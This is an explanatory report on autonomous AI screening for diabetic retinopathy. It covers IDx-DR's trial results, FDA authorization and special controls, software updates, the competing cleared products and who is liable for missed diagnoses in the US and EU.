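The rows with lower prevalence are realistic for some screening programs. In *Application of artificial intelligence-based dual-modality analysis*, ophthalmologists found referable retinopathy, a threshold close to mtmDR, in 45 of 600 people (7.5%) at a community hospital. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, the share was 11.7% in an Oslo pilot with 128 people. Both groups were small and from outside the United States.

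At a prevalence of 10%, 1.5% of patients with a negative result would have mtmDR, compared with 4.3% in the trial, mostly because the disease would be rarer.

Using the same sensitivity in every row is also an approximation, so the last digit of these percentages means little. Where the disease is rarer it may also be milder, and the software made nearly all its mistakes on mild cases, so its sensitivity may be lower there.

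### Repeatability and usability

A test can be accurate on average and still give the same patient different results depending on who operates the camera. To check for this, IDx brought back 24 people from the trial, 12 with mtmDR and 12 without. Each went through the full imaging procedure ten times, with three operators, two cameras of the same model, and at least 15 minutes between sessions.

This produced 240 sets of images. The software rejected five, all from one person, and 234 of the other 235 results matched the usual result for the person tested. The exception was a positive result from a person whose other nine results were negative. The FDA summary's statement that the other 23 people had identical results in all ten sessions can't be quite right, because the person with five rejected sets had at most five results.

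The study found that operators and individual cameras added little variation. But it included only 24 people, so as many as a fifth of patients could have results that sometimes change. Patients close to the threshold are the most likely to be affected, and the summary doesn't include how many of them took part.

IDx ran usability tests to find out whether beginners could take the pictures. In three early phases, it tried out and revised the camera, the imaging procedure and the training with people who had no experience. The trial was the final test. The target was for operators to get four usable photographs from at least 80% of the people who completed the procedure, and they got them from 96%.

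That success depended on repeated attempts and eye drops. Only 64.7% of participants had usable photographs after the first attempt. Operators got usable photographs from 76.4% without dilation, and the other 23.6% needed the drops, which can take 30 minutes to work. A clinic that does not dilate pupils would get no result for about a quarter of its patients and would fall short of IDx's 80% target.

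### What the trial left open

The software's disease results went straight to the contractor, and staff at the practices never saw them. This was good for the measurement, but the software had no influence on anyone's care, so the trial could not show whether doctors would tell patients about a referral, whether patients would go, or whether fewer people would lose their sight.

Keane and Topol consider this gap serious because of the history of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using such software for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. Years later, a large study found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate. Keane and Topol want trials that assign some patients to the software and follow what happens to their vision, though they accept that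 this won't always be feasible. Such trials are difficult for retinopathy, which takes years to cause blindness. Later randomized trials of IDx-DR measured outcomes that appear sooner. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* measured screening and follow-up rates among young people, and *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* measured how many patients specialists could see.

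The trial was not designed to test for other eye diseases, but the reading center noted some of them. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six. Another 26 had deposits or thinning that can indicate age-related macular degeneration, and the software cleared 13. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with an enlarged cup have glaucoma, so perhaps two of the 819 needed a referral for glaucoma and did not get one. The trial was much too small to measure how often the software would clear someone with a rare emergency such as a detached retina. A false alarm for diabetic disease can sometimes refer a patient who needs a doctor for another reason. Among the eyes EyeArt wrongly flagged, the reading center found one with a blocked central vein and one with a swollen optic disc, and both patients needed a doctor.

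The investigators found no significant effect of race on sensitivity or specificity, but this does not establish that the software works equally well across racial groups. The analysis included only 12 Asian participants, so it could have missed a large difference in that group.

The results also apply only to the Topcon NW400, which cost about $18,000 in 2018. When the company wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it improved the software and ran a new prospective study at eight primary care practices in 2023. The new camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

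## Getting authorization in the United States

IDx filed its De Novo request for IDx-DR on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April, 89 days later. The agency had already given the product Breakthrough designation, a status for devices that could diagnose or treat a serious condition better than the existing options. Makers of these devices get more contact with reviewers while they plan their studies, and the FDA gives their applications priority, but they still have to show that their devices are safe and effective.

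The 89 days the FDA took to review IDx-DR do not include the planning beforehand. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, the trial's accuracy thresholds reflected regulatory requirements set in advance, so IDx and the agency had probably discussed what would count as success before the first patient enrolled. iHealthScreen waited longer for clearance of a similar product, iPredict-DR, even though its task was easier because the FDA could compare the product with IDx-DR. The agency received its application on 24 November 2025 and cleared it 220 days later.

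News reports often call these products "approved", as in ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). In FDA terminology, the agency approves Class III devices, clears devices through the 510(k) process and grants De Novo requests. It has not approved any of the retinal products in this sense.

The 2018 decision authorized one product and created a new type of device, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with its own special controls. The FDA did not publish the classification in the Federal Register until January 2022, in *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022). Competitors did not have to wait for publication, and the agency cleared the first competing product in 2020.

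The definition of the device type covers software that evaluates images of the eye "for diagnostic screening to identify retinal diseases or conditions". It doesn't mention clinicians. Each product's autonomy comes from its own indication, which allows clinics to use it to "automatically detect" mtmDR. The definition isn't limited to diabetes, so software for another retinal disease could belong to the same type if the FDA found it substantially equivalent to a product already in it.

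### What the special controls require

The special controls address the risks of false positives, false negatives and operators failing to provide usable photographs. eCFR's *Title 21* lists the six controls at section 886.1100.

The control on software documentation covers faults in the system around the diagnosis. With IDx-DR, a computer in the clinic sends the photographs over the internet to company servers, which send back the result. The company therefore has to analyze the hazards of the whole system and plan for the failure of any component, so that a lost connection, for example, doesn't lead to a wrong report. It also needs a process for dealing with security weaknesses, because an attacker could alter results or shut down the service.

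The same control requires the company to describe its algorithms and to work out how the camera affects accuracy. For IDx-DR this led to a minimum image size of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The FDA rated the software a "major level of concern", the category that needed the most documentation. The reason for this category, according to the company summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, which covers a competing product, is that a hidden flaw could seriously injure a patient through incorrect or delayed information.

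The control on clinical data addresses the risk of wrong diagnoses. The company must report the sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, for every result the software can give, and test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it. The company must also measure how much the results vary between operators and between cameras.

One clause of this control covers statistics. A person's two eyes usually have similar disease, so 1,000 eyes from 500 people provide less information than 1,000 eyes from separate people. If both eyes always had the same disease and received the same result, the second eye would add no information, and a confidence interval that treated all 1,000 eyes as independent would be about 30% too narrow. IDx avoided this problem by counting patients instead of eyes. Eyenuk's EyeArt gives a separate result for each eye,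 so Eyenuk calculated its intervals with a method that treats each person's eyes as a group.

Two controls deal with bad photographs. The company must provide a training program for camera operators and test whether people who complete it can do the job. The FDA did not set a length for the training. IDx gave its operators four hours, while iPredict-DR's operators train themselves in at most half an hour.

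Another control requires the company to write a protocol for later changes to the software.

The last control, on labeling, addresses the risk that doctors will misunderstand a result. The company must warn doctors on the label not to use the software to look for other diseases. It must also tell them that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that advising the patient to get follow-up care is critical. The label must include a summary of the trial so that a clinic can compare its own patients with the participants. This is the only control that covers what happens after the result, and a company meets it by including the required text, whether or not doctors follow it.

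The rule sets no minimum sensitivity, specificity or number of diseased patients, and it requires no particular reference standard, so each company settles these with the FDA. In its first trial, AEYE Health had to show that the lower confidence limits exceeded 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. In the FDA summary for IDx-DR, the lower limits are 81.9% and 86.9%, so IDx-DR would have missed both targets by 0.1 percentage points. That difference has no clinical importance, but products of the same type clearly did not have to meet the same targets.

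### Changing the software after authorization

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) clearance before it sells a changed version of its device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is hard to judge for software, because retraining a model can alter thousands of answers without any visible change to the product. The protocol requires the company to set the criteria for seeking a new clearance before it has a particular update it wants to release.

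IDx's protocol sets how much the device's specifications can change before the company must make a new submission. The FDA was concerned that an altered algorithm could produce more false positives or false negatives. IDx can release smaller changes without asking the agency, but it must still review, approve and document them under the general quality rules for device makers. The FDA (2026) reminded iHealthScreen of these rules in its clearance letter for iPredict-DR.

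The evidence submitted for a change depends on how much the change could affect the diagnosis. In June 2021 the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR with a new user interface. Innolitics lists no clinical data for that submission, only software checks and a usability study in which untrained operators took the photographs. In June 2022 the agency cleared version 2.3, which had a new classifier for deciding whether photographs are good enough. The company tested this change by running the old and new versions on stored images from the 2017 trial.

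Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives the results for 850 participants. Sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%, but the share of people who got a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. The new version detected 171 of 195 people with mtmDR, compared with 173 of 198 before. Its sensitivity was higher only because it gave no result for three more people with the disease. The gain in specificity also came with fewer results, 614 instead of 621 among people without mtmDR. Neither difference is large enough to matter, and the company needed to show only that the new version was equivalent.

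Rerunning stored images is cheap, but it cannot reproduce a visit to the clinic. In 2017 the operators stopped taking photographs once the old classifier accepted them. If the new classifier rejects those photographs, nobody can go back and take better ones, so the test may understate how many patients would get a result. A company that repeatedly uses the same images and knows them well may also tune new versions to those patients without meaning to, and the results will then look better than they would in new patients.

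Getting authorization for a new camera took much more work. AEYE Health already had clearance for a desktop camera when it applied to use a handheld one, and it submitted two prospective studies in which beginners took the photographs.

The submission for version 2.3 was dated September 2021, almost nine months before clearance. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid this delay. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to authorize such plans along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, explains how it will build and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can release a change that follows it and passes the tests without another submission.

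The older protocol therefore establishes when the company must go back to the FDA, whereas a PCCP lets it make specified changes that would otherwise require going back. Suppose IDx had written a PCCP for replacing its image-quality classifier, under which sensitivity on the trial images could fall by no more than one point and at least 95% of participants had to get a result. Version 2.3 would have narrowly passed and could have gone to clinics immediately. Adding a second disease would have fallen outside the plan and required a new application.

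In June 2026 the FDA (2026) published an order creating the device type "radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan". This software takes measurements from medical images, and the FDA's definition includes functions such as selecting a view and outlining structures. The software's design specifications include the planned modifications.

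A PCCP is riskier for autonomous diagnostic AI than for software that assists a clinician. When software outlines an organ for a radiologist, the radiologist may notice that an update has made the outlines worse. A primary care doctor who gets a retinal result can't notice such a decline, so the tests in the plan would have to catch every important problem. Tests on stored images would probably not be enough, for the reasons that apply to version 2.3.

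### The products that followed IDx-DR

510(k) clearance requires substantial equivalence, which means that a product has the same intended use as its predicate and that any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA cleared EyeArt, the first product to use IDx-DR as a predicate, in August 2020. Eyenuk had designed its trial for a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt*.

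Eyenuk then narrowed its data to suit the easier route. Its analysis kept 655 of the 942 people who had agreed to take part. The company excluded 122 people enrolled at retina specialists' clinics, 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, and participants under 22, which made the remaining group resemble the patients for whom clinics could already use IDx-DR.

Because Eyenuk was second, it didn't have to argue which class its device belonged in, but it still had to run a trial, which was the main cost. Many 510(k) applicants rely on laboratory tests, but the special controls for retinal software require clinical data. AEYE Health and iHealthScreen also ran prospective trials with a reading center as the reference standard.

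Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorizations for this kind of product as of August 2026. Its table leaves out the June 2021 update to IDx-DR's interface and the EyeArt v2.2.0 update, which the FDA cleared on 16 June 2023.

| Date | Product | Camera | Trial size | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Imageability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2018 | IDx-DR | Topcon NW400 | 819 analyzed | 87.4% (81.9–92.9) | 89.5% | 96.1% |
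| 3 August 2020 | EyeArt | Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF | 655 analyzed | 94.4% of eyes | 86.3% of eyes | 97.3% of eyes |
| 17 June 2022 | IDx-DR v2.3 | Topcon NW400 | 850, stored images | 87.7% | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| 10 November 2022 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400 | 462 analyzed | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 91.4% | over 99% (company figure) |
| 23 April 2024 | AEYE-DS, study 1 | Optomed Aurora, handheld | 317 enrolled | 92% (79–97) | 94% | 99% |
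| 23 April 2024 | AEYE-DS, study 2 | Optomed Aurora, handheld | 362 enrolled | 93% (80–97) | 89% | 99% |
| 2 July 2026 | iPredict-DR | iCare DRSPlus | 871 analyzed | 85.6% (80.3–89.7) | 91.8% | 99.1% |

The EyeArt figures combine four groups that Eyenuk reported separately. They count eyes, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The study populations also differed. About 24% of participants in the IDx-DR trial had mtmDR, compared with 12% in the AEYE-DS handheld studies, which did not recruit extra high-risk patients. Because of these differences, ranking the products by sensitivity would mean little.

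### EyeArt's second answer

Besides mtmDR, EyeArt checks for vision-threatening retinopathy, meaning severe or proliferative disease or macular edema. A clinic can use this second result, which IDx-DR does not provide, to refer the more urgent patients first. Across the four groups, EyeArt detected 38 of the 41 eyes with vision-threatening disease.

The evidence on vision-threatening disease is weakest in the most important group, the 45 people whom primary care clinics enrolled in order of arrival. Only four of their eyes had the disease. EyeArt detected all four, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 51% to 100%. Urgent results are also often wrong, because the disease is rare. In the largest primary care group, 22 of the 69 eyes with an urgent result (32%) had vision-threatening disease. Many of the others may have had milder retinopathy that needed a referral anyway,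 so false urgent results may do less harm than the percentage suggests.

### AEYE-DS and small numbers of diseased patients

AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye, centered on the macula, the central part of the retina. In the desktop trial, which ran at seven sites in the United States and one in Israel, it found 53 of 57 people with mtmDR and cleared 370 of 405 without it. AEYE Health also tested a version with two photographs per eye, which found one more case but gave 11 more false alarms, for a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 88.6%. Taking one photograph is quicker and the loss in detection was small, though 57 cases are too few to measure that loss precisely.

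The company enrolled 531 people but could fully analyze only 462. Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* repeats the company's statement that more than 99% of participants in its studies got a result. If that holds for the desktop camera, most of the other 69 people must have been left out for other reasons, such as reference images that the reading center could not grade.

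The handheld version could reach people who never visit a clinic with a desktop machine, because staff can carry the camera. About nine in ten participants did not need eye drops (FDA, 2024), compared with about three-quarters in the IDx-DR trial. In the second handheld study, 75% of people got a result at the first attempt, and the software did significantly better in people under 55 than in older people.

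Both handheld studies reported a sensitivity above 90%, but very few participants had the disease. The published intervals are consistent with the software detecting about 34 of 37 cases in the first study and 37 of 40 in the second. With only 37 cases and a measured sensitivity of 92%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 97%, so the software might miss between 3 and 21 of every 100 patients with the disease. Combining the studies gives about 71 of 77 cases detected and an interval of roughly 84% to 96%, which is still wide. To match the 198 cases in the IDx-DR trial without recruiting extra high-risk patients, AEYE Health would have needed about 1,650 participants.

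Eyes On Eyecare (2024) attributes the desktop results and the first set of handheld results to the same phase 3 trial, so the two clearances probably rest partly on the same patients. Using the same patients makes the comparison between cameras fairer but provides less independent evidence than two separate trials would. The 2026 paper by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues presents three AEYE-DS studies together, but most of its authors work for the company, and an independent group would have more reason to look for patients on whom the software fails.

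Every clearance specifies which cameras can be used, so a clinic can use AEYE-DS only with the handheld cameras listed in its clearance. IDx's successor company, Digital Diagnostics, developed a handheld product called LumineticsGo. LumineticsGo is not among the eight authorizations on the August 2026 list, so the company's 2023 study with a handheld camera had not led to an FDA clearance by then.

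### iPredict-DR and the meaning of equivalence

iPredict-DR has the lowest sensitivity in the table, and the FDA still found it substantially equivalent to IDx-DR. In the company summary published with the clearance, iHealthScreen points out that its analysis counted people as diseased when the reading center could not grade their reference photographs. If some of them had healthy eyes and the software cleared them, the analysis recorded misses that were not real. The rule could also have helped the software, since it earned a correct detection for each ungradable person it flagged. The summary has no count of these people, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

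The summary has two small problems. Its definitions put ETDRS level 20 on both sides of the threshold, presumably by mistake. It also reports usable images for only 863 of 871 people but includes all 871 in the sensitivity and specificity calculations, so the other eight must have been counted as either positive or negative. iHealthScreen may have counted them as positive, since the software tells such patients to see an eye-care professional. Eight people could change the sensitivity by a few points at most, which would not change the overall result.

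Agreement between operators is a greater concern. When three operators photographed the same eyes, the iPredict-DR results all agreed for 91% of eyes. In a similar EyeArt study, they agreed for 90.3%. About half of the iPredict-DR study group had the disease, and results for patients near the threshold can easily differ between photographs, so disagreement could be less common in an ordinary clinic. AEYE-DS did better, with 39 of 41 sets of results in agreement, though that study had only 21 participants. iHealthScreen had set its target for iPredict-DR at 80%, which the software would have met even if results had disagreed for one eye in five.

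Critics of the 510(k) route worry that each product can be slightly worse than the one before it, so a long chain of equivalent devices could end with one much worse than the original. Retinal software has not followed this pattern so far. EyeArt and AEYE-DS had higher sensitivities than IDx-DR, and the intervals for iPredict-DR and IDx-DR overlap heavily. iHealthScreen also compared iPredict-DR directly with IDx-DR instead of with a later product. But the special controls set no fixed minimum performance that would prevent such a decline.

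### Outside the retina

A company with autonomous software for chest X-rays or mammograms can't use IDx-DR as its predicate, because the intended uses differ. Each new field needs its own De Novo grant or premarket approval. For a De Novo grant, the company would have to convince the FDA that rules on testing and labeling are enough to control the risk of missed cancers when no clinician reviews the images.

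The FDA's device types for other images leave the diagnosis to a clinician, as the eCFR rule for cancer-scoring software does. In May 2025 the FDA granted a De Novo request from Clairity for software that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a normal screening mammogram. The software's intended use, reproduced by Innolitics, excludes diagnosing or detecting cancer, recommending care and serving as the only basis for a clinical decision. A radiologist can't easily check such a prediction by looking at the mammogram, so the FDA limited how doctors may use it.

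None of these products gives a diagnosis that replaces a clinician's reading. Among the imaging devices covered here, only retinal software does so. AutoPap, the earlier exception for cervical slides, needed premarket approval.

A De Novo grant means that a device had no predicate, not that it works without a clinician. People can confuse the two because they associate the route with IDx-DR, but Clairity's product also came through De Novo and may not decide anything alone. TytoCare's April 2026 De Novo for ear-infection software extends the retinal precedent only if its indication lets the software make the diagnosis, not just point out signs of infection to a clinician.

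Diagnosing ear infections would be a reasonable candidate for autonomy by some of the criteria that apply to retinopathy. Many ear infections clear up without treatment, and a child whose missed infection gets worse will usually have symptoms within days. The weak point is that a false positive can lead straight to an unnecessary antibiotic before a specialist sees the child.

UpDoc's patient-facing device (June 2026) manages a known disease rather than diagnosing one. It uses a language model to adjust a patient's treatment within limits that a physician has set. If an adjustment takes effect before the physician sees it, the device belongs at a higher level of the AMA's taxonomy than retinal software, which only recommends a referral.

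Such limits make treatment software safer because a physician can cap the dose, which limits the harm from even the worst answer. Diagnosis has no equivalent limit because an all-clear is either right or wrong, and the harm from a wrong one depends on the disease. Experience with treatment software is therefore weak evidence about whether software can safely diagnose alone.

### Decision support and generative AI

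Some medical software needs no FDA authorization. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that support clinicians' decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a program must not analyze medical images, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them instead of relying mainly on the software. A tool that reads a patient's record and reminds the doctor of a guideline can meet these conditions.

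Autonomous retinal software fails two of the legal conditions for exempting decision-support software from device regulation. It analyzes images, and the primary care doctor who gets the result can't independently judge the reasons for it. The condition on images applies even when a specialist checks every answer, so assistive software for radiologists is also a regulated device. The FDA issued new guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but guidance only interprets the law and can't remove a condition that Congress wrote. A company therefore can't avoid review by describing an image-reading diagnostic program as decision support.

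The existing controls are harder to apply to generative AI. Retinal software has a short list of possible results, so a company can report the sensitivity and specificity of each one. A language model can produce any sentence, and it may answer the same question differently the next day. News reports in September 2026 described an FDA pilot for generative AI devices. A company with a generative diagnostic product would first have to define which answers count as errors, then test enough conversations to find the rare, dangerous errors.

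## Deciding who is liable when no clinician reads the result

In the United States, state law and private contracts determine who pays when diagnostic software misdiagnoses a patient. The FDA decides whether a company may sell the software, but it doesn't compensate patients for misdiagnoses.

The usual liability rules are based on a person interpreting the image. When a radiologist overlooks a tumor, the patient sues the radiologist, who examined the scan and was trained to interpret it. The family doctor who ordered the scan is usually not liable, because doctors may reasonably rely on a specialist's report. With IDx-DR, the family doctor relies on a report from software instead of a specialist.

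Hanhart and colleagues ask whether the primary care clinician, the developer, or the ophthalmologist should be liable for a missed case. The ophthalmologist is easy to rule out, since a doctor who never saw the patient or the photographs normally owes that patient no duty of care. Choosing between the clinician and the developer is harder.

### Malpractice, product liability and indemnity

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, did worse than a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done, and injured them as a result. A wrong diagnosis alone isn't enough, because a radiologist who misses a tumor that competent colleagues would also have missed has not been negligent. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence, so a clinic can be liable for a camera operator's careless mistake.

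Product liability applies to companies that sell products with defects in manufacturing, design, or warnings. Manufacturing defects rarely arise with software, since every clinic gets the same copy. To prove a design defect, patients in many states have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The maker of a prescription device usually has to warn the physician but not the patient. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product.

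A contractual indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. A software company can promise to pay if a patient sues the clinic over a wrong result. The patient can still sue the clinic, and the company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. A clinic can also promise to cover the software company's losses.

Together these rules can leave a patient without compensation. In its main trial, IDx-DR missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. A family doctor who followed the label was probably not negligent toward those 13. The software performed as well as the trial predicted, so its maker can argue that it has no defect. And if the clinic isn't liable to the patient, an indemnity doesn't pay out. The same gap exists when a human reader makes a mistake that isn't negligent, but the software's maker has measured its miss rate and printed it on the label.

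Even a patient with a good claim may find it hard to prove. In Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School lists the likely obstacles: getting information about how the product works, proposing a better design, and showing that the software caused the bad outcome. The companies, hospitals and doctors may also blame one another, or have contracts that move liability between them. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote a report on the subject with Cohen, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

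### The American Medical Association's policy

According to the AMA's summary of its 2019 policy (AMA, 2019), liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. For autonomous systems used in screening, diagnosis or treatment, that is the developer.

AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints the current text, which the association last reaffirmed in 2025. Under this text, developers of autonomous systems "must accept" liability for harm arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, by carrying medical liability insurance and through their agreements with users. A hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a system takes all the liability if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk. A company that enforces a confidentiality clause about flaws or patient harm is liable for any harm.

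The word "misdiagnosis" makes this policy broader than product liability, because it covers wrong answers even when nobody finds a defect. If lawmakers or contracts adopted the policy literally, the 13 missed patients would have a claim against the developer for any resulting harm.

The policy has no legal force, and the AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from it. The policy is also hard to reconcile with another AMA policy, which holds that with few exceptions a qualified human should be able to override the software in medical decisions. The second policy defines a qualified human as a physician who could provide the same service without AI. Most family doctors can't grade retinal photographs, so IDx-DR would have to be one of the exceptions.

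In the AMA's 2026 annual survey, physicians ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI (AMA, *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*, 2026). An AMA framework released in October 2026 assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). An AMA issue brief later that month divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticized the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026).

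On 9 November the association's House of Delegates adopted a further policy, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will lobby for laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice. Under the policy, when a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician. This wording is narrower than the 2019 policy's because it requires a defect. For autonomous software, that difference determines whether the policy would hold the company liable for an ordinary, expected miss.

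Lawmakers do not have to follow the AMA. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) reports that California's new laws hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in patient care.

### What the maker of IDx-DR promised

Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, publicly accepted the AMA's position. In the association's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, he said, "We see liability as essential," and compared the company with a doctor, who is liable for a diagnosis. He has also said that the company carries malpractice insurance. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), which he wrote with Danny Tobey and Danton Char, limits the principle to harm from the software's output when a clinic uses it properly and within its label. The paper also calls it wrong to hold clinicians fully liable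 for a diagnosis they wouldn't be comfortable making themselves.

The promise also has a commercial purpose. A family doctor who has never diagnosed retinopathy carries no risk of misdiagnosing it and would be reluctant to buy a test that added this risk.

The manufacturer's public promise to accept liability is well documented, but the contract containing its terms does not appear to be public. Hanhart and colleagues state as fact that the manufacturer assumes contractual liability for diagnostic errors, relying on earlier publications rather than the contract. Digital Diagnostics, as the company is now called, has praised the AMA's policy of making developers of autonomous AI responsible for liability, but that does not show what its own contracts say.

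The value of the promise depends on the missing details. A cap on payments might be far below the cost of one patient's blindness. The contract might cover only damages that a court awards, or also the clinic's legal fees and settlements. It would also have to specify whether a missed case within the published error rate counts as a diagnostic error. A clinic should get these terms in writing before it relies on the company's statements.

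Hanhart and colleagues call the arrangement exceptional and write that most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians. They use the term "liability sinks" for professionals who must answer for AI decisions they have little control over. But most vendors sell assistive software, which leaves the diagnosis to a clinician, so their disclaimers are less surprising. Other makers of autonomous retinal software are a more relevant comparison, and Eyenuk, AEYE Health and iHealthScreen do not appear to have made a similar public promise.

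### Four cases

The cases below assume an American clinic that uses IDx-DR and a maker that honors its promise. No court has settled them, so the answers are predictions from general principles.

In the first case, the photographs are good, the software returns a negative result, and a year later the patient has lost some vision. The family doctor is probably not liable, because competent family doctors don't grade retinal photographs and this doctor used the product as directed. That would change if the patient had mentioned blurred vision, since the label excludes people with symptoms.

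The maker is the more natural defendant. If the clinic kept the photographs, experts can grade them and see what was visible that day, an advantage the patient would lack if an eye doctor had missed the disease during an examination. If they find proliferative retinopathy, the patient can argue that something malfunctioned, because the software flagged all 16 trial participants with that stage. If they find disease just over the threshold, the maker can reply that the label disclosed such misses and that disease this mild seldom causes vision loss within a year. The patient might argue that a competitor with higher measured sensitivity has a better design, but the trials differ too much to prove that it would have caught this case. So the maker would probably be liable for missing severe disease but might owe nothing for missing a mild case.

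In the second case, the software gives no result because the photographs are poor, and nobody repeats the test or refers the patient. The clinic would probably be liable, since the software worked as it should and the clinic didn't follow the label's instruction to retest or refer. The clinic itself may be at fault, as well as the camera operator, particularly if it never uses eye drops and its managers made no plan for the many missing results. The maker would share the blame if the screen made a missing result look like a negative one.

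The third patient gets a positive result, but nobody arranges a visit to an eye specialist. The physician or clinic would probably be liable for this too, because failing to act on an abnormal test is a familiar kind of malpractice claim, and it doesn't matter much whether software or a laboratory produced the result. The outcome is less clear when the doctor told the patient to see a specialist and the patient didn't go. In most states a court can reduce the damages by the patient's share of the fault, so the clinic's notes about what it told the patient would matter a great deal. Some patients don't go because they can't get or afford an appointment, and clinics that screen without checking on follow-up take a risk that the maker's promise doesn't cover.

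The fourth case is use outside the label, for instance on a pregnant woman whose retinopathy progresses quickly after a false all-clear. American doctors may legally use a device in ways the FDA did not authorize, but they need a good medical reason. In this example the label warned against the use, and the maker's indemnity would very likely exclude it, so the doctor or clinic would probably be liable. The patient must still show that the departure from the label caused the harm. If the only departure was that the patient was 21 instead of 22, the software might have missed the disease even in a patient who was 22.

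The maker could be liable in the fourth case if its sales staff encouraged the use, or if it set up the software with a camera that the FDA had not authorized. A patient's lawyer might also argue that the software should not run when someone enters an age below the limit. This claim is stronger than most design claims because the alternative design is cheap.

### How the authorization route affects lawsuits

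Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Companies argue that this rule preempts, or overrides, state law, so a jury can't hold them liable for a device that the FDA let them sell. How far the argument succeeds depends on the device's route to market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The Court reasoned that the 510(k) process examines whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. It also noted that the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on premarket approval.

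*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter with premarket approval burst inside Charles Riegel's artery. The Court held that approval sets federal requirements for that device, so state law could not require a safer design or a different warning. Patients can still sue if the company violated the FDA's requirements. Riegel's doctor had used the catheter in a kind of artery the label warned against and inflated it beyond the stated limit, so the case also resembles the fourth case above.

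IDx-DR's De Novo grant falls between these rulings, and the Supreme Court has not decided a case about a De Novo device. The company could argue that the FDA reviewed the software's safety and imposed special controls, making the software more like Riegel's catheter. The patient probably has the better argument, at least for a missed diagnosis. The special controls set no minimum sensitivity, so a jury that found the software too inaccurate would not contradict any of them.

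Claims about warnings are more vulnerable to dismissal, because the controls do require certain statements on the label. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that a tampon maker should have warned more strongly about toxic shock syndrome. Tampons are a Class II device, but the FDA had specified what the warning must cover, and the company had complied. Digital Diagnostics could make the same argument if a patient claimed the label should have said more about glaucoma. The FDA's control on that subject is less detailed than the tampon rule, which weakens the argument.

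The FDA cleared the competing products and later versions of IDx-DR through the 510(k) process, so *Lohr* applies to them more directly. AutoPap, the Pap smear machine, had premarket approval, so *Riegel* would have applied if a woman had sued over a cancer it missed. If the FDA required premarket approval for autonomous cancer software, patients would have the weakest right to sue over it, even though it had passed the FDA's strictest review.

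No court appears to have ruled on a misdiagnosis by autonomous diagnostic AI, but that is only weak evidence that the products are safe. A patient who gets a false all-clear may never learn of it, because disease found a year later looks like new disease. Companies can also settle privately. The AI lawsuits that have concluded involve other products. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes five suits by families who blamed chatbots for suicides and mental health crises among minors, all settled in January 2026. Settlements don't set a precedent, so how courts would treat a wrong medical answer from software remains an open question.

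### The European Union's new directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 on product liability replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The old rules still cover products put on the market earlier.

American courts are divided on whether software is a product. The directive defines it as one, both on a clinic's computer and on a company's server. Companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless.

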